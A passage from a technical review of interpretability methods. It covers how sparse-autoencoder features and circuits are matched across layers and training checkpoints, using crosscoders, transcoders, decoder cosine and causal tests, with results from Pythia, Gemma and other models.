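The main evidence against relying on decoder cosine comes from Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026), in *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*. In September 2026 they built an atlas of transitions between two neighbouring layers. Each entry is a triple:

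state feature + update feature → target feature

The state feature is in the stream before the layer, the update feature is in what the layer's MLP adds, and the target feature is in the stream afterwards. For the small model Pythia-160M, they trained SAEs for all three places, using the step from layer 7 to layer 8, and ran the model on 20 million tokens. They then looked for triples in which the state feature s and the update feature u together predict the target feature t better than we would expect from each separately:

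score = (average of t given s and u − average given s − average given u + overall average) / standard deviation of t

If t averages 0.1 overall, 0.2 when s is active, 0.3 when u is active and 1.0 when both are, the numerator is 1.0 − 0.2 − 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.6. Without the subtractions, triples of very common features would rank highly just because those features are often active together.

Finally, on tokens where s and u were both active, they removed u's contribution from the MLP's output and measured the change in t. They called the effect strong if it was at least two standard deviations of t. They repeated the procedure on the larger Gemma-3-4B but tested only the 30,000 highest-ranked triples.

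| | Pythia-160M | Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| triples in the atlas | 262,735 | 231,198 |
| triples tested by ablation | 262,735 | 30,000 |
| strong effects | 38,125 | 12,139 |
| strong effects with both cosines below 0.7 | 88.0% | 53.6% |
| strong effects with both cosines below 0.4 | 62.1% | 18.9% |

The two cosines measure the target's similarity to the state feature and to the update feature. In Pythia, following only links with a cosine of at least 0.7 would miss almost nine in ten of the strong transitions. The Gemma result is weaker, because taking the 30,000 triples with the highest cosine between update and target would have found 68.2% of the strong effects. Droste and colleagues also don't know what the untested Gemma triples would have shown.

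Simple geometry explains how a feature can have strong causes that don't resemble it. Take two vectors of length one that are 120 degrees apart:

(1, 0) + (−0.5, 0.87) = (0.5, 0.87)

Two vectors of length one, 120 degrees apart, have a sum of length one whose cosine with each of them is only 0.5. If the state feature writes the first vector and the update feature writes the second, the target feature may point along the sum. Both causes are then essential, but neither passes a cosine threshold of 0.7. This happens more easily with more causes. For example, three perpendicular contributions of equal strength each have a cosine of 0.58 with their sum.

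In Pythia's strong transitions, though, the target typically had a moderate cosine with the update feature and a cosine close to zero with the state feature. A state feature at right angles to the target adds nothing in the target's direction, so it probably acts through the MLP by helping to switch on the update feature. In a smaller experiment, ablating the state feature strongly affected the update feature in 91.9% of the 4,096 highest-ranked pairs. Comparing decoder vectors can't reveal this effect, because it depends on what the MLP does with its input.

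These results are evidence against using cosine similarity to find a feature's causes, but not against using it to test whether a direction persists. In a strong triple, two features feed a third, but neither has to be the same feature as the third. The percentages also count triples rather than features, so a target feature could have a near-perfect counterpart in the previous layer and still appear in dozens of other triples with low cosines.

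Among triples whose update and target had a cosine of at least 0.7, 70.2% had strong effects, compared with 14.5% of all triples in Pythia. A high cosine therefore usually indicates a strong effect, but many triples with strong effects have lower cosines.

If Droste and colleagues calculated the standard deviation over all tokens, some of the "strong" effects may be modest changes to rare features. For example, a feature that is active on 1% of tokens, always with strength 1, has a standard deviation of about 0.1, so a change of two standard deviations is only a fifth of its normal strength.

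### One feature for many layers

Instead of training separate SAEs and matching them afterwards, a researcher can train one dictionary for all the layers together. This is the crosscoder, which Lindsey and colleagues introduced. Let h(l) be the stream after layer l. The crosscoder reads from every layer to calculate a single list of feature strengths, z, and then rebuilds every layer from that list:

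z = ReLU(W(1)h(1) + W(2)h(2) + … + W(L)h(L) + b)

h(l) ≈ z₁d(1, l) + z₂d(2, l) + … + zₘd(m, l) + c(l)

Here d(i, l) is feature i's decoder vector in layer l, and b and c(l) are constants. Each feature has one strength per token but a different decoder vector in each layer. Training minimises the squared reconstruction error, added up over the layers, plus a penalty:

λ · Σᵢ zᵢ · (‖d(i, 1)‖ + ‖d(i, 2)‖ + … + ‖d(i, L)‖)

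A crosscoder's decoder vectors can have any length, so a feature can be strong in some layers and absent from others. For example, suppose a feature has the decoder vectors (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (0, 0.5) in three layers. When its strength is 2, it adds (2, 0), (1.6, 1.2) and (0, 1) in those layers. The first and last vectors are perpendicular, so matching by decoder cosine would not pair them, but they belong to the same crosscoder feature.

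A crosscoder treats features in different layers as the same if they are active on the same data. Lindsey and colleagues contrast this with an earlier method by Yun and colleagues, which fitted a single dictionary of directions to all layers and so treated features as the same if they had the same direction.

The difference mattered in the 18-layer model that Lindsey and colleagues studied. Most features were strongest in one layer and faded in the layers around it, often gradually. Their directions were much more stable than chance would predict, but still drifted substantially, even in layers where the feature was strong. MLPs seem to be partly responsible. The researchers found many features in both the residual stream before an MLP and the MLP's output, but pointing in rather different directions. This would explain why decoder cosine works best for neighbouring layers.

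A crosscoder can also simplify circuits. Lindsey and colleagues imagine two features that persist through several layers and combine to form a third. Separate SAEs would need 13 features to describe this, most of them copies, whereas an ideal crosscoder would need three. In their experiments, crosscoders reconstructed the layers better than separate SAEs with the same total number of features, but needed about twice as much computation to reach the same loss. They presented this work as preliminary.

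Sharing one list of strengths fixes the ratio between a feature's strengths in different layers, so a crosscoder can't use one feature for something that fades by layer 9 in some texts and persists to the end in others. A crosscoder can also merge different things that merely occur together. Suppose that layer 2 has a feature for the word "Paris", layer 12 has one for the capital of France, and the two are active on the same tokens with the same strength. Merging them leaves the penalty unchanged and frees a place in the dictionary. The result would look like a single feature that drifts across layers, although what it represents has changed.

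*Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) instead trains the features in each layer to predict those in the next, starting at the output and working backwards. It then matches features that predict each other, regardless of their directions. Crosscoders can also compare models or checkpoints instead of layers, as *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) does.

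### Features that skip layers

A crosscoder describes activations, but circuit researchers also need to know how one feature produces another. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda explored transcoders for this purpose in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024). A transcoder predicts an MLP's output from its input, using a wider layer in which few features are active at once. It therefore approximates a step of the model's computation, whereas an SAE only reconstructs one set of activations.

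Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, extended this to a cross-layer transcoder. Each feature reads from the stream at one layer, k, and can write to the output of the MLP in that layer and every later one. If x(k) is the stream and y(l) the output of the MLP in layer l,

z(k) = JumpReLU(W(k)x(k))

y(l) ≈ D(1→l)z(1) + D(2→l)z(2) + … + D(l→l)z(l)

JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero, and D(k→l) contains the decoder vectors that features from layer k use to write to layer l. Replacing the real MLPs' outputs with these predictions gives a replacement model. For an 18-layer model, the best replacement predicted the same next token as the original on half of a varied set of prompts. To study one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add back the errors, freeze the attention proportions, and draw an attribution graph. Its nodes include the active features, and its edges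 show how much one node contributes to another.

Graphs made with a cross-layer transcoder have much shorter paths. The average path from the prompt to the output had 2.3 steps, compared with 3.7 when each layer had its own transcoder. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the separate transcoders produced a path of seven features, all for Copenhagen. The cross-layer transcoder reduced them to features in layer 1 that write directly to the later layers.

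This removes the need to match the seven features, but it may also remove part of the mechanism. With separate transcoders, Ameisen and colleagues saw the Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and then Copenhagen and Denmark features kept strengthening each other. The cross-layer graph can't show this interaction. They note that if the original model works that way, the simpler graph is unfaithful to it.

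*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows, in a toy model with a known circuit, that a transcoder can replace a multi-step computation with a sum of one-step computations that gives the same result. Common sparsity penalties encouraged this replacement. Suppose A causes B in the next layer, and B causes C in the layer after that. If B is active exactly when A is, a feature for A can write B's and C's contributions directly. One active feature then replaces three, so the penalty can be smaller, but the graph no longer shows that C depends on B.

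Interventions can catch some of these errors. If a researcher suppresses B in the original model and C disappears, the shortcut from A to C is wrong. Ameisen and colleagues compared the effects of interventions in the two models and found them reasonably similar one layer later, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The differences grew considerably over further layers.

### Direction, meaning and causal role

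The methods make different mistakes because they test different claims:

| Method | Same direction? | Same meaning? | Same causal role? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CKA | no, compares whole layers | no | no |
| decoder cosine and SAE Match | yes | only indirectly | no |
| flow graphs | yes, one layer at a time | only indirectly | no, but ablation can test the links |
| optimal transport | no | yes, by the tokens on which features are active | no |
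| crosscoder | no, directions may drift | partly, by joint activity | no |
| transition atlas | no | no | tests whether one feature affects another |
| cross-layer transcoder | no | partly, by merging copies | suggests causes that need testing |

None of these methods directly tests whether two features have the same causal role. Such a test would have to compare what activates each feature and what each one changes. The transition atlas comes closest, but it measures whether one feature affects another. Two features can do the same job without affecting each other, as parallel backups might.

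A feature's causal role can also change across layers while its meaning stays the same. Cho and colleagues ablated single-token features throughout Gemma-2-2B and measured how far the score for each feature's own token fell. With one set of SAEs, the average drop was 0.020 for features in the first quarter of the layers and 0.262 for those in the last quarter. Ablating early features disrupted the following layers more, while ablating late ones affected the output more directly. An early and a late feature for "Cruz" could therefore have the same direction and meaning but different effects.

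The effect of removing a feature depends on the kind of SAE used, even within one layer. In layer 22, two kinds of SAE each had a feature for "al", as in "et al." Removing one lowered the token's score by 0.38, and removing the other lowered it by 2.72. Any comparison of causal roles between layers should at least use the same kind of SAE in both.

Two features can match in direction, meaning and role without being at the same level of mechanism, because levels depend on a chosen phenomenon and matching doesn't. For example, a circuit that names the country of a city may use the Copenhagen feature in layer 6 and ignore an identical feature in layer 12, in which case only the first is a component of that circuit. Conversely, the Copenhagen and Denmark features may both be direct parts of the circuit, and so at the same level, although they differ in all three ways.

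How features are matched can even change a mechanism's levels. If a researcher treats the seven Copenhagen features as separate, each can be a direct part of the circuit. Treating them as one component that keeps Copenhagen active from layer to layer makes them parts of that component and moves them one level down, although the cosines between them stay the same.

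## How is a feature followed through training?

A researcher can look up the same attention head at step 1,000 and at step 100,000 because the head keeps its place in the checkpoint file, but a feature has no fixed place. If a researcher trains a separate SAE on each checkpoint, feature 512 in one dictionary is unrelated to feature 512 in the next. The dictionaries also contain partly different features, as happens even when researchers train SAEs on identical activations. A feature that seems to vanish between two checkpoints may therefore still be in the model and only be missing from the second SAE.

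Comparing directions is less informative between checkpoints than between layers, because two checkpoints don't share a residual stream. If training slowly rotated a feature's direction, together with all the weights that write and read it, the network would behave as before, but the cosine between the old and new decoder vectors could fall to zero.

Researchers can also match features by when they are active. *Features have life history. And we should care* (2026) trains an SAE at every checkpoint and runs all of them on the same texts. It pairs features one to one between neighbouring checkpoints, and keeps a pair only if the two features' activations have a correlation of at least 0.5. A chain of such pairs is a feature's lineage. But a lineage breaks whenever one SAE in the series misses the feature. Researchers can avoid matching by passing one dictionary on from checkpoint to checkpoint,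 or by training one dictionary on all the checkpoints at once.

### Passing a dictionary on

*Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) took the first approach with a method called SAE-Track. It trains an SAE from scratch on the first checkpoint, then starts each later SAE from the weights of the previous one. The network's activations change only a little with each training step, so each SAE is already nearly right for the next checkpoint. In the main experiment, on a Pythia model with 410 million weights, the first SAE needed 300 million tokens and each later one needed only 5 to 15 million.

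A feature's index, meaning its number in the dictionary, now tends to refer to similar features throughout training. Xu and colleagues followed 256 indices by looking at the texts on which each was most active. Features for single tokens, such as "century", existed before training began. Features for broader concepts, such as user authentication, formed gradually out of noise. Some indices moved to a different token or concept. One index was at first active on "firm" in both of its senses, as in "hold firm" and "oil firm", but by the end its strongest activations were all on the company sense.

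Decoder vectors also kept rotating after the features' meanings had stabilized. A test that required a fixed direction would therefore classify features as changed even though their meanings had stayed the same.

When an index moves to a new concept, the network may have changed what a direction represents, or the SAE may have assigned the index to a different direction. Xu and colleagues accept that strict tracking is impractical for this and other reasons, and present SAE-Track as a tool for studying general trends. They also ran the method backwards, starting from the final SAE, and saw much the same overall pattern. This is good evidence for the trends but doesn't test individual features. A researcher could test those by passing a dictionary forward to the last checkpoint and then back to the first, and checking whether each index returned to the feature it began with.

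### Training one dictionary on all checkpoints

A crosscoder works for checkpoints as it does for layers. The checkpoints share one list of feature strengths per token, called the shared code, but each checkpoint has its own decoder vectors. A feature therefore keeps the same index across checkpoints by design.

Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, used this method to study how models learn grammar. They chose versions of Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM with about 1 billion weights. The developers of these three families of language models have published many checkpoints. Their crosscoders had 16,384 features and covered the output of a middle layer at two or three checkpoints.

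They chose checkpoints by tracking the model's accuracy on subject-verb agreement, such as giving "have" a higher probability than "has" after "The octopi", and how similar the middle layer's activations were between checkpoints. In Pythia, accuracy rose from near chance at 128 million training tokens to over 90% at 4 billion, and the activations changed greatly over the same period. They therefore studied Pythia at 128 million, 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens, the last being the end of training, long after accuracy had levelled off.

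The relative decoder norm, which Lindsey and colleagues had introduced, measures how strongly a feature is present at one checkpoint compared with another. If d(1) and d(2) are its decoder vectors at the two checkpoints,

relative decoder norm = ‖d(2)‖ / (‖d(1)‖ + ‖d(2)‖)

A score near 0 means that the feature is mostly present at the earlier checkpoint, and a score near 1 means that it is mostly present at the later one. Bayazit and colleagues added a measure of what the feature does. Let E(1) and E(2) be its indirect effects, meaning how much the model's preference for the correct verb falls when the feature's strength goes to zero. Then

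relative indirect effect = |E(2)| / (|E(1)| + |E(2)|)

The two scores can disagree about the same feature:

| | Earlier checkpoint | Later checkpoint | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| length of decoder vector | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.75 |
| indirect effect | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.25 |

By its norm, this feature belongs mostly to the later checkpoint, but it matters more to the task at the earlier one. This could happen if the model came to represent something more strongly but relied on it less for choosing verbs. The ratio doesn't show that both effects are tiny. Effects of 0.3 and 0.1 would give the same score, but Bayazit and colleagues set effects below 0.1 to zero, so they would leave this feature out. The ratio also ignores signs, so a feature that helped by 0.3 at one checkpoint and hurt by 0.3 at the other would score 0.5, the same as a feature whose effect hadn't changed.

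With three checkpoints, each feature gets three shares that add up to one. These are some of the features that mattered for agreement in Pythia:

| The feature is active on | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| the ending "-ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| the noun "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| plural nouns for people, such as "scientists" | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
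| nouns made from verbs, such as "performance" | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Features for whole grammatical classes replaced detectors for particular tokens, and this continued after accuracy had stopped improving. OLMo showed a similar trend over a longer period. In BLOOM, which was trained on text in many languages, some early features covered a single language, such as one for the main verb in English. Later features more often covered several languages, though Hindi and Arabic shared fewer features with the other languages, and most of those Hindi shared were for punctuation and brackets.

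The researchers labelled only the most influential features in each model, by hand and without seeing the scores. The crosscoders also fitted late checkpoints less well than early ones. Replacing Pythia's activations with the three-checkpoint crosscoder's reconstruction raised its prediction loss by 0.03 at 1 billion tokens and by 0.54 at 286 billion, so the final model probably had features that the crosscoder missed.

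Bayazit and colleagues estimated the effects from gradients instead of ablating every feature. To check the estimates, they ablated ten important features per task, one at a time, and compared the damage at the two checkpoints. In Pythia, the ratio of damage had an average rank correlation of 0.95 with the relative indirect effect and 0.79 with the relative decoder norm. This supports using the relative indirect effect, but the test is easier for that measure because it is itself an estimate of what ablation would do. In OLMo, the relative decoder norm did slightly better for one pair of checkpoints.

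### When features form

Comparing two or three checkpoints shows that a feature appeared, but only roughly when. In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues trained crosscoders on 32 checkpoints at once, 20 of them from before step 10,000. They studied Pythia models with 160 million and 6.9 billion weights, and their crosscoders had dictionaries of up to 98,304 features.

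Most features followed one of two patterns. Some already existed in the random network, weakened and recovered around step 128, and then slowly faded. Others began to form around step 1,000 and peaked at various times later. Most of the features that formed during training lasted for more than 60% of the checkpoints. Some appeared abruptly and others gradually.

Pythia is trained on about 2 million tokens per step, so it has processed about 2 billion tokens by step 1,000. This is between the 1-billion and 4-billion-token checkpoints that Bayazit and colleagues chose, and so within the period when they saw grammar improve.

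To test whether complex features form later, Ge and colleagues had a language model rate the complexity of 100 features from 1 (a single word) to 5 (a theme that unites varied contexts). More complex features tended to peak later, but the correlation was only 0.31, which accounts for about a tenth of the variation. Some types of feature appeared in a clearer order. Features that depend on the previous token appeared around steps 1,000 to 5,000, while features for repeated text mostly appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000.

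Features for repeated text thus appeared much later than the induction heads that Olsson and colleagues followed in other models, which formed between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training. Both results can be right, because an induction head can start copying before the middle layer has a separate feature for repetition.

Ge and colleagues suggest that training has two phases. In the first, the model mostly learns how common each token is and which tokens tend to follow which. Its loss quickly approached the lowest value possible with those statistics alone. In the second phase it builds features. To measure how crowded the features were, they gave each one a dimensionality:

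Dᵢ = ‖dᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (d̂ᵢ · dⱼ)²

where d̂ᵢ is dᵢ scaled to length one. Two perpendicular features of equal length each get 1, while two that point the same way each get 0.5, because they share one dimension. The total over all features fell until around step 1,000 and then rose, which suggests that the old features were squeezed together before new ones spread out. This is consistent with two phases, but a crosscoder with fewer features than the network could also miss part of the change.

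They also tested how features affect performance. On sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are", features for plural nouns appeared earlier in training than features that mark the end of a phrase like "near the desk". At checkpoints throughout training, ablating a few dozen features ruined performance, and keeping only a few dozen restored it. On the name task, however, the top features alone could not restore performance.

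### Features in the unembedding

A feature's effect on the output can also change because another part of the network has changed, such as the unembedding, the matrix that turns the final stream vector into logits. The unembedding has one row of weights for each token, and a token's logit is the dot product of its row with the final stream vector.

Suppose a feature for plural subjects adds (0, 1) to the final stream vector at two checkpoints. At the earlier checkpoint, the row for "are" minus the row for "is" equals (1, 0), so the feature doesn't affect the choice between them. At the later one, the difference is (0, 1), so the feature raises "are" by 1 relative to "is". The relative decoder norm is 0.5, because the feature adds the same vector at both checkpoints, but the relative indirect effect is 1.

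In *Learning to Read Out* (October 2026), He, Shen and colleagues found that such delays occur in real models. At step 512 of the largest Pythia model they studied, a simple classifier could read almost perfectly from the final stream vectors whether a sentence's subject was plural, but the model's own choice between verb forms was still at chance. Some features that seem to become important early in training may therefore have existed for a while before the unembedding could use them.

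A method called parameter-trajectory crosscoding follows the unembedding through training. Its crosscoder reconstructs every token's unembedding row, rather than activations, at 32 checkpoints. The method requires only the saved weights and covers the whole vocabulary, including tokens that a sample of text might miss.

In three Pythia models, the unembedding changed most between steps 512 and about 1,600, or 0.4% to 1.1% of the way through training. This window was the same for 20 of 21 dictionaries. During roughly the same period, a token's unembedding row became enough to tell whether the word belonged to a category such as animals. A larger OLMo model changed most at a similar stage, but its peak wasn't clearly distinguishable from chance.

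The histories of individual features were less stable. In the 1-billion-weight Pythia model, 24% of features peaked early and then decayed. When the researchers retrained the crosscoder without the checkpoints before step 256, this share fell to 0.02%. Those features may have faded by step 256, so the smaller figure doesn't show that they were never there. But statements such as "a quarter of features decay early" depend on the choice of checkpoints.

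### Features that a network forgets

A network that learns one task and then another often gets much worse at the first. In *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (January 2026), Masip, van de Ven and colleagues described what could happen to a feature in such cases. Its vector can rotate towards those of other features, so that they overlap more. The vector can also become shorter, which they call fading. Or later parts of the network can fail to adjust to the change and so read the wrong direction.

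Fading matters because features overlap. Masip and colleagues measure a feature's capacity, its share of the available space, which Ge and colleagues call dimensionality. Suppose two features of length one have a cosine of 0.6. Each has a capacity of 1 / (1 + 0.36) ≈ 0.74. If the first fades to half its length without changing direction, its capacity drops to 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.36) ≈ 0.41, because interference from the other feature is now large compared with its own signal.

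Researchers trained an image network on five tasks in turn, each requiring it to tell two kinds of object apart, and then trained a crosscoder on the five checkpoints. As accuracy on old tasks fell, the decoder vectors of the features that had mattered for those tasks became shorter, but their overlap with other features barely changed. The researchers also built new output weights that read the features along their current directions. If accuracy had fallen mainly because the old weights misread the features, the new weights should have restored it. Accuracy recovered for the first task but hardly at all for the others, so the fading of the features was probably the main cause.

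This was a small demonstration, and features overlapped more in a second version of the experiment, where the network had to choose among all the classes. The evidence for fading also comes mostly from the lengths of decoder vectors, which can be misleading.

### When a shared feature looks new

In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared a base model, Gemma 2 2B, with the chat model that Google made by training it further. These are in effect two checkpoints of one network. A standard crosscoder found 3,176 features whose decoder vectors were close to zero in the base model. Most of these features were present in the base model too, although the near-zero vectors made it look as if chat training had created them.

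The cause is the sparsity penalty, which charges each feature for the length of its decoder vector in each model. Suppose a feature contributes 0.1 to the base model's activations and 1 to the chat model's whenever it is active. If n is the size of the contribution that the crosscoder learns for one of the models, the loss is

(true contribution − n)² + λn

The best n is the true contribution minus λ/2, or zero if that would be negative. With λ = 0.2, the best n is 0.9 for the chat model and 0 for the base model. The relative decoder norm is then exactly 1, so the feature looks entirely new. Minder and colleagues call this complete shrinkage.

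The other problem is called latent decoupling. A crosscoder can use one feature to represent something that both models share, or two features that each serve one model. If the decoder vectors have length one and each feature's strength is 1, the penalty is 2λ either way. Because the penalty doesn't favour the single feature, the crosscoder may show an old feature disappearing and a new one appearing when neither happened. In Gemma, some of these pairs pointed in exactly the same direction.

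Minder and colleagues developed latent scaling to detect both problems. They calculate what multiple of a feature's direction in the chat model best fits the base model's activations, then divide it by the multiple that best fits the chat model's activations. A result near 0 means the feature really is specific to the chat model, and a result near 1 means it is equally present in both. If the feature is in the part of the base activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct, the cause is shrinkage. If other features have already reconstructed it, the cause is decoupling.

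The researchers replaced the penalty with BatchTopK, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest features across a batch of texts. BatchTopK puts no direct pressure on the length of decoder vectors, and using two features where one would be enough takes up two of the limited places. Most of the features that then looked specific to the chat model were in fact specific to it. They also explained more of the difference between the models. The researchers added sets of features to the base model's activations and ran the chat model's remaining layers on the result. Near the start of a response, the half of the features with the most one-sided decoder norms closed 50% of the gap between the models' predictions, and the other half closed 6%. With the standard crosscoder, the more one-sided half did no better than the other.

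Studies of earlier training have the same problem. Bayazit and colleagues used the standard penalty, and the relative indirect effect doesn't avoid the artefact, because if the penalty has shrunk a feature's decoder vector to zero at one checkpoint, removing the feature there has zero effect. A score of 1 for the later checkpoint can therefore mean either that the feature is new or that the crosscoder failed to represent it at the earlier checkpoint. Ge and colleagues, and He, Shen and colleagues, used a penalty that levels off for large contributions. This should reduce the problem, but the penalty still pushes small contributions toward zero at nearly full strength, and a feature's contributions are small when it is starting to form.

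Researchers can check how often a crosscoder finds differences that don't exist by giving it two copies of the same model. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) reports this test on two copies of a Llama model, where every feature had a relative norm between 0.49 and 0.51, as expected for identical models. *ChronoLens* (2026), which uses crosscoders to study how language changes over time, recommends trusting the results only if the crosscoder finds at least twice as many specific features as in a comparison of this kind, where there should be none.

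Crosscoders can also miss a new feature altogether. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, point out that a feature that helps to reconstruct both models' activations reduces the loss more than one that helps with only one model's, so crosscoders tend to learn shared features first. On artificial data with known features, crosscoders always learned the features specific to one model later. Setting aside part of the dictionary for each model recovered more of these features, but also produced more false positives, which can make an old feature look new.

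### What a constant index establishes

Even with accurate decoder norms, a constant index doesn't establish that a latent represents the same feature throughout training. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) notes that crosscoders avoid matching by tying the dictionaries together. The method assumes that a feature has the same strength on a given token at every checkpoint, apart from a scale factor, so it can't test this assumption.

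Early in training, the feature for "firm" was active on both senses of the word, and later only on companies. A crosscoder can't describe this with one feature, because the feature's relative strengths on "hold firm" and "oil firm" can't change during training. It would need one feature for the word in general, which fades, and another for companies, which appears later. SAE-Track describes the same history as one feature that becomes more specific. Whether one feature changed or another replaced it therefore depends on the method rather than the network. Minder and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem, since their crosscoder can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that has become active on different texts.

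In their largest dictionary for the small Pythia model, Ge and colleagues found three features for long repeated passages, each present in a different period of training. The number of such features grew with dictionary size, but almost exactly one was present at any checkpoint after step 2,000. A researcher who followed one index would see a feature vanish, although the network had probably only refined it.

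An index can also stay constant when the network has no single lasting feature. The crosscoder calculates each feature's strength from all the checkpoints together, so a late checkpoint can determine when a feature counts as active early on. Suppose the final model has a feature for plural subjects, while the early model only has separate features for words such as "teachers" and "keys". The crosscoder can still use the average of those words' vectors as the plural feature's early decoder vector, and the feature will then seem to have existed from the start.

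Ge and colleagues argue that crosscoders shouldn't merge unrelated features, because features that are active on different tokens would spoil each other's reconstructions. This argument holds when the tokens differ, but not when they largely coincide, as with plural subjects and plural words. They also trained simple classifiers to predict from one checkpoint's activations whether a feature was active, and these had lower errors where the feature's decoder vector was longer (the average correlation was −0.87). This supports using the vector's norm as a measure of the feature's strength. But the classifiers were trained on labels from the shared code, so they can't test whether that code is right. Most features also turned so sharply around step 1,000 that their directions before and after were nearly perpendicular, so little besides the shared code connects a feature before the turn with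 the same feature after it.

An independent test would have to identify the feature at each checkpoint without using the crosscoder. A researcher could train several ordinary SAEs separately on each checkpoint and check whether any of them has a feature active on the same tokens, in texts not used to train the crosscoder. The activation matching in *Features have life history. And we should care* already does most of this.

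Directions could be compared in a similar way. To test features that seemed specific to one model, Jiralerspong and Bricken fitted a linear map from that model's activations to another's, without using the crosscoder. They used the map to translate a feature's direction, added the original direction to the first model's activations and the translated one to the second's, and checked whether both models' behaviour changed in the same way. A map between checkpoints would show whether a feature's direction had rotated with the rest of the activations or the feature had been replaced.

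The test should also compare what the features do. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) recommends reporting both how many matched features have similar directions and how many have the same effect on the output when ablated. Between early checkpoints, this comparison would have to allow for changes in the unembedding.

Passing all of these tests would show that two checkpoints contain equivalent features, but not that one feature persisted between them. Jiralerspong and Bricken's crosscoder also gave features of Llama and Qwen the same index, although neither model developed from the other. To separate similarity from persistence, a researcher could use the versions of Pythia that Ge and colleagues studied, which began from different random weights, and train a crosscoder on early checkpoints from one version and late checkpoints from another. No feature could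 persist through this mixed series, because its early and late checkpoints come from different networks. If the crosscoder found as many features that appeared to last there as in a real training run, a constant index would not be evidence that a feature had survived training.

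## Can a circuit stay the same while its parts change during training?

Attention heads keep their places throughout training, but the set of heads that make up a circuit can change. In a note to *Levels*, Craver describes the same problem in a rat's spatial memory system. If the system is one thing that lasts the rat's whole life, it has different parts at different times, like the ship of Theseus, whose owners replaced its planks one by one. If it is only the system that learns one maze, its parts still differ from moment to moment. At a single instant it can't learn, because learning is a change. Craver concludes that we have to say what makes the whole one thing before we can say what its parts are.

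A circuit is simpler than the rat's memory in one respect. A network can continue repeated text with its weights frozen, so one checkpoint contains the complete mechanism. Researchers need a criterion of sameness only when they compare checkpoints.

### Four criteria and one exchange of roles

At least four criteria are available:

- **Position:** two components are the same if they have the same place in the architecture.
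- **Continuity:** they are the same if a series of small weight changes leads from one to the other.
- **Causal role:** they are the same if the same things activate them and they have the same effects.
- **Algorithm:** they are the same if they carry out the same step of the same algorithm.

These criteria give different answers for a circuit in Pythia-1B. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) examines how the model chooses "are" over "is" after "The keys to the cabinet". The model has to carry the information that "keys" is plural to the position of "cabinet", where it predicts the verb. At step 2,000 of training, two heads in layer 15 did almost all of this. By step 18,000, a head in layer 13 had become the most important, and it remained so until training ended at step 143,000. Accuracy stayed high throughout, at 99.0% at step 2,000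 and 94.8% at the end.

Let A be the leading early head (head 7 in layer 15) and B the late one (head 7 in layer 13).

| Criterion | Early A and late A | Early A and late B | Early circuit and late circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| position | same | different | different |
| continuity | same | different | same, if its parts changed gradually |
| causal role | different | same | same |
| algorithm | different | same | same, if described coarsely |

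Matching single heads by position gives the same result here as matching them by continuity, but the results can differ when the heads come from separate training runs. Two networks that started from different random weights both have a head 7 in layer 13, although no series of training steps connects the two heads.

A component can also keep its role while the circuit's algorithm changes. An induction head would do so if a network that continues repeated text switched from using shifted keys to using pointer arithmetic.

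The criterion that matters depends on the researcher's goal. A researcher who plans to disable agreement by ablating head A needs to know that A is no longer the leading head at the end of training, while one who wants to reuse an explanation of the early circuit cares more about whether the algorithm has stayed the same.

### The parts that stayed

Yao, Boguraev and colleagues tested each head in two ways, measuring the model's preference for the correct verb as a difference in log probability. The intact final model's preference was 3.48. Replacing B's output with its average reduced the preference to 1.15, so B accounted for (3.48 − 1.15) / 3.48 = 67% of it. Replacing B's output with its output on the matching sentence about a single key changed the preference to −1.25. Changing the whole sentence would have given −3.48, so B alone produced 68% of the change from 3.48 to −3.48.

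The neurons that process the subject were more stable than the heads. The researchers ranked these neurons and found the smallest top-ranked group that accounted for at least half of the preference on both tests. At step 18,000 this group had 21 neurons, 18 of which were still in the corresponding group at the end of training. But the relevant neurons sent their information mostly through head A early in training, later through both heads, and mainly through B by the end.

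A mechanism consists of parts and their organisation, so counting shared neurons overstates how much of this one survived. Its algorithm also changed, if we describe it in enough detail. A wrote its output in layer 15, the model's last, so no later layer could process it. In the sparse circuit that the researchers extracted from the final model, eight neurons in layers 14 and 15 process B's output, some favouring the correct verb and some opposing it. In a less detailed description, both circuits register the subject's number, carry it forward and select a verb form.

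### A constant score can hide a changing mechanism

Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In the short window when induction heads formed, this advantage rose from under 0.15 to about 0.4 nats, a unit of prediction loss. It then stayed constant for the rest of training. They warn that the mechanism behind it may still have changed, because the model's predictions at the 50th token kept improving, and maintaining the same advantage over a better baseline may take additional mechanisms. In small models without MLPs, ablation showed that induction heads provided almost all of the advantage until the end of training. Olsson and colleagues had no such ablations for their largest models.

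An induction head can form suddenly even though the weights change continuously. Muşat and colleagues proved that in their simplified setting the weights stay within a 19-dimensional part of the parameter space, and they found that movement along only three dimensions accounts for the head's emergence. We can therefore trace the head continuously back to random weights, but we have to look at its causal role to tell when it became an induction head.

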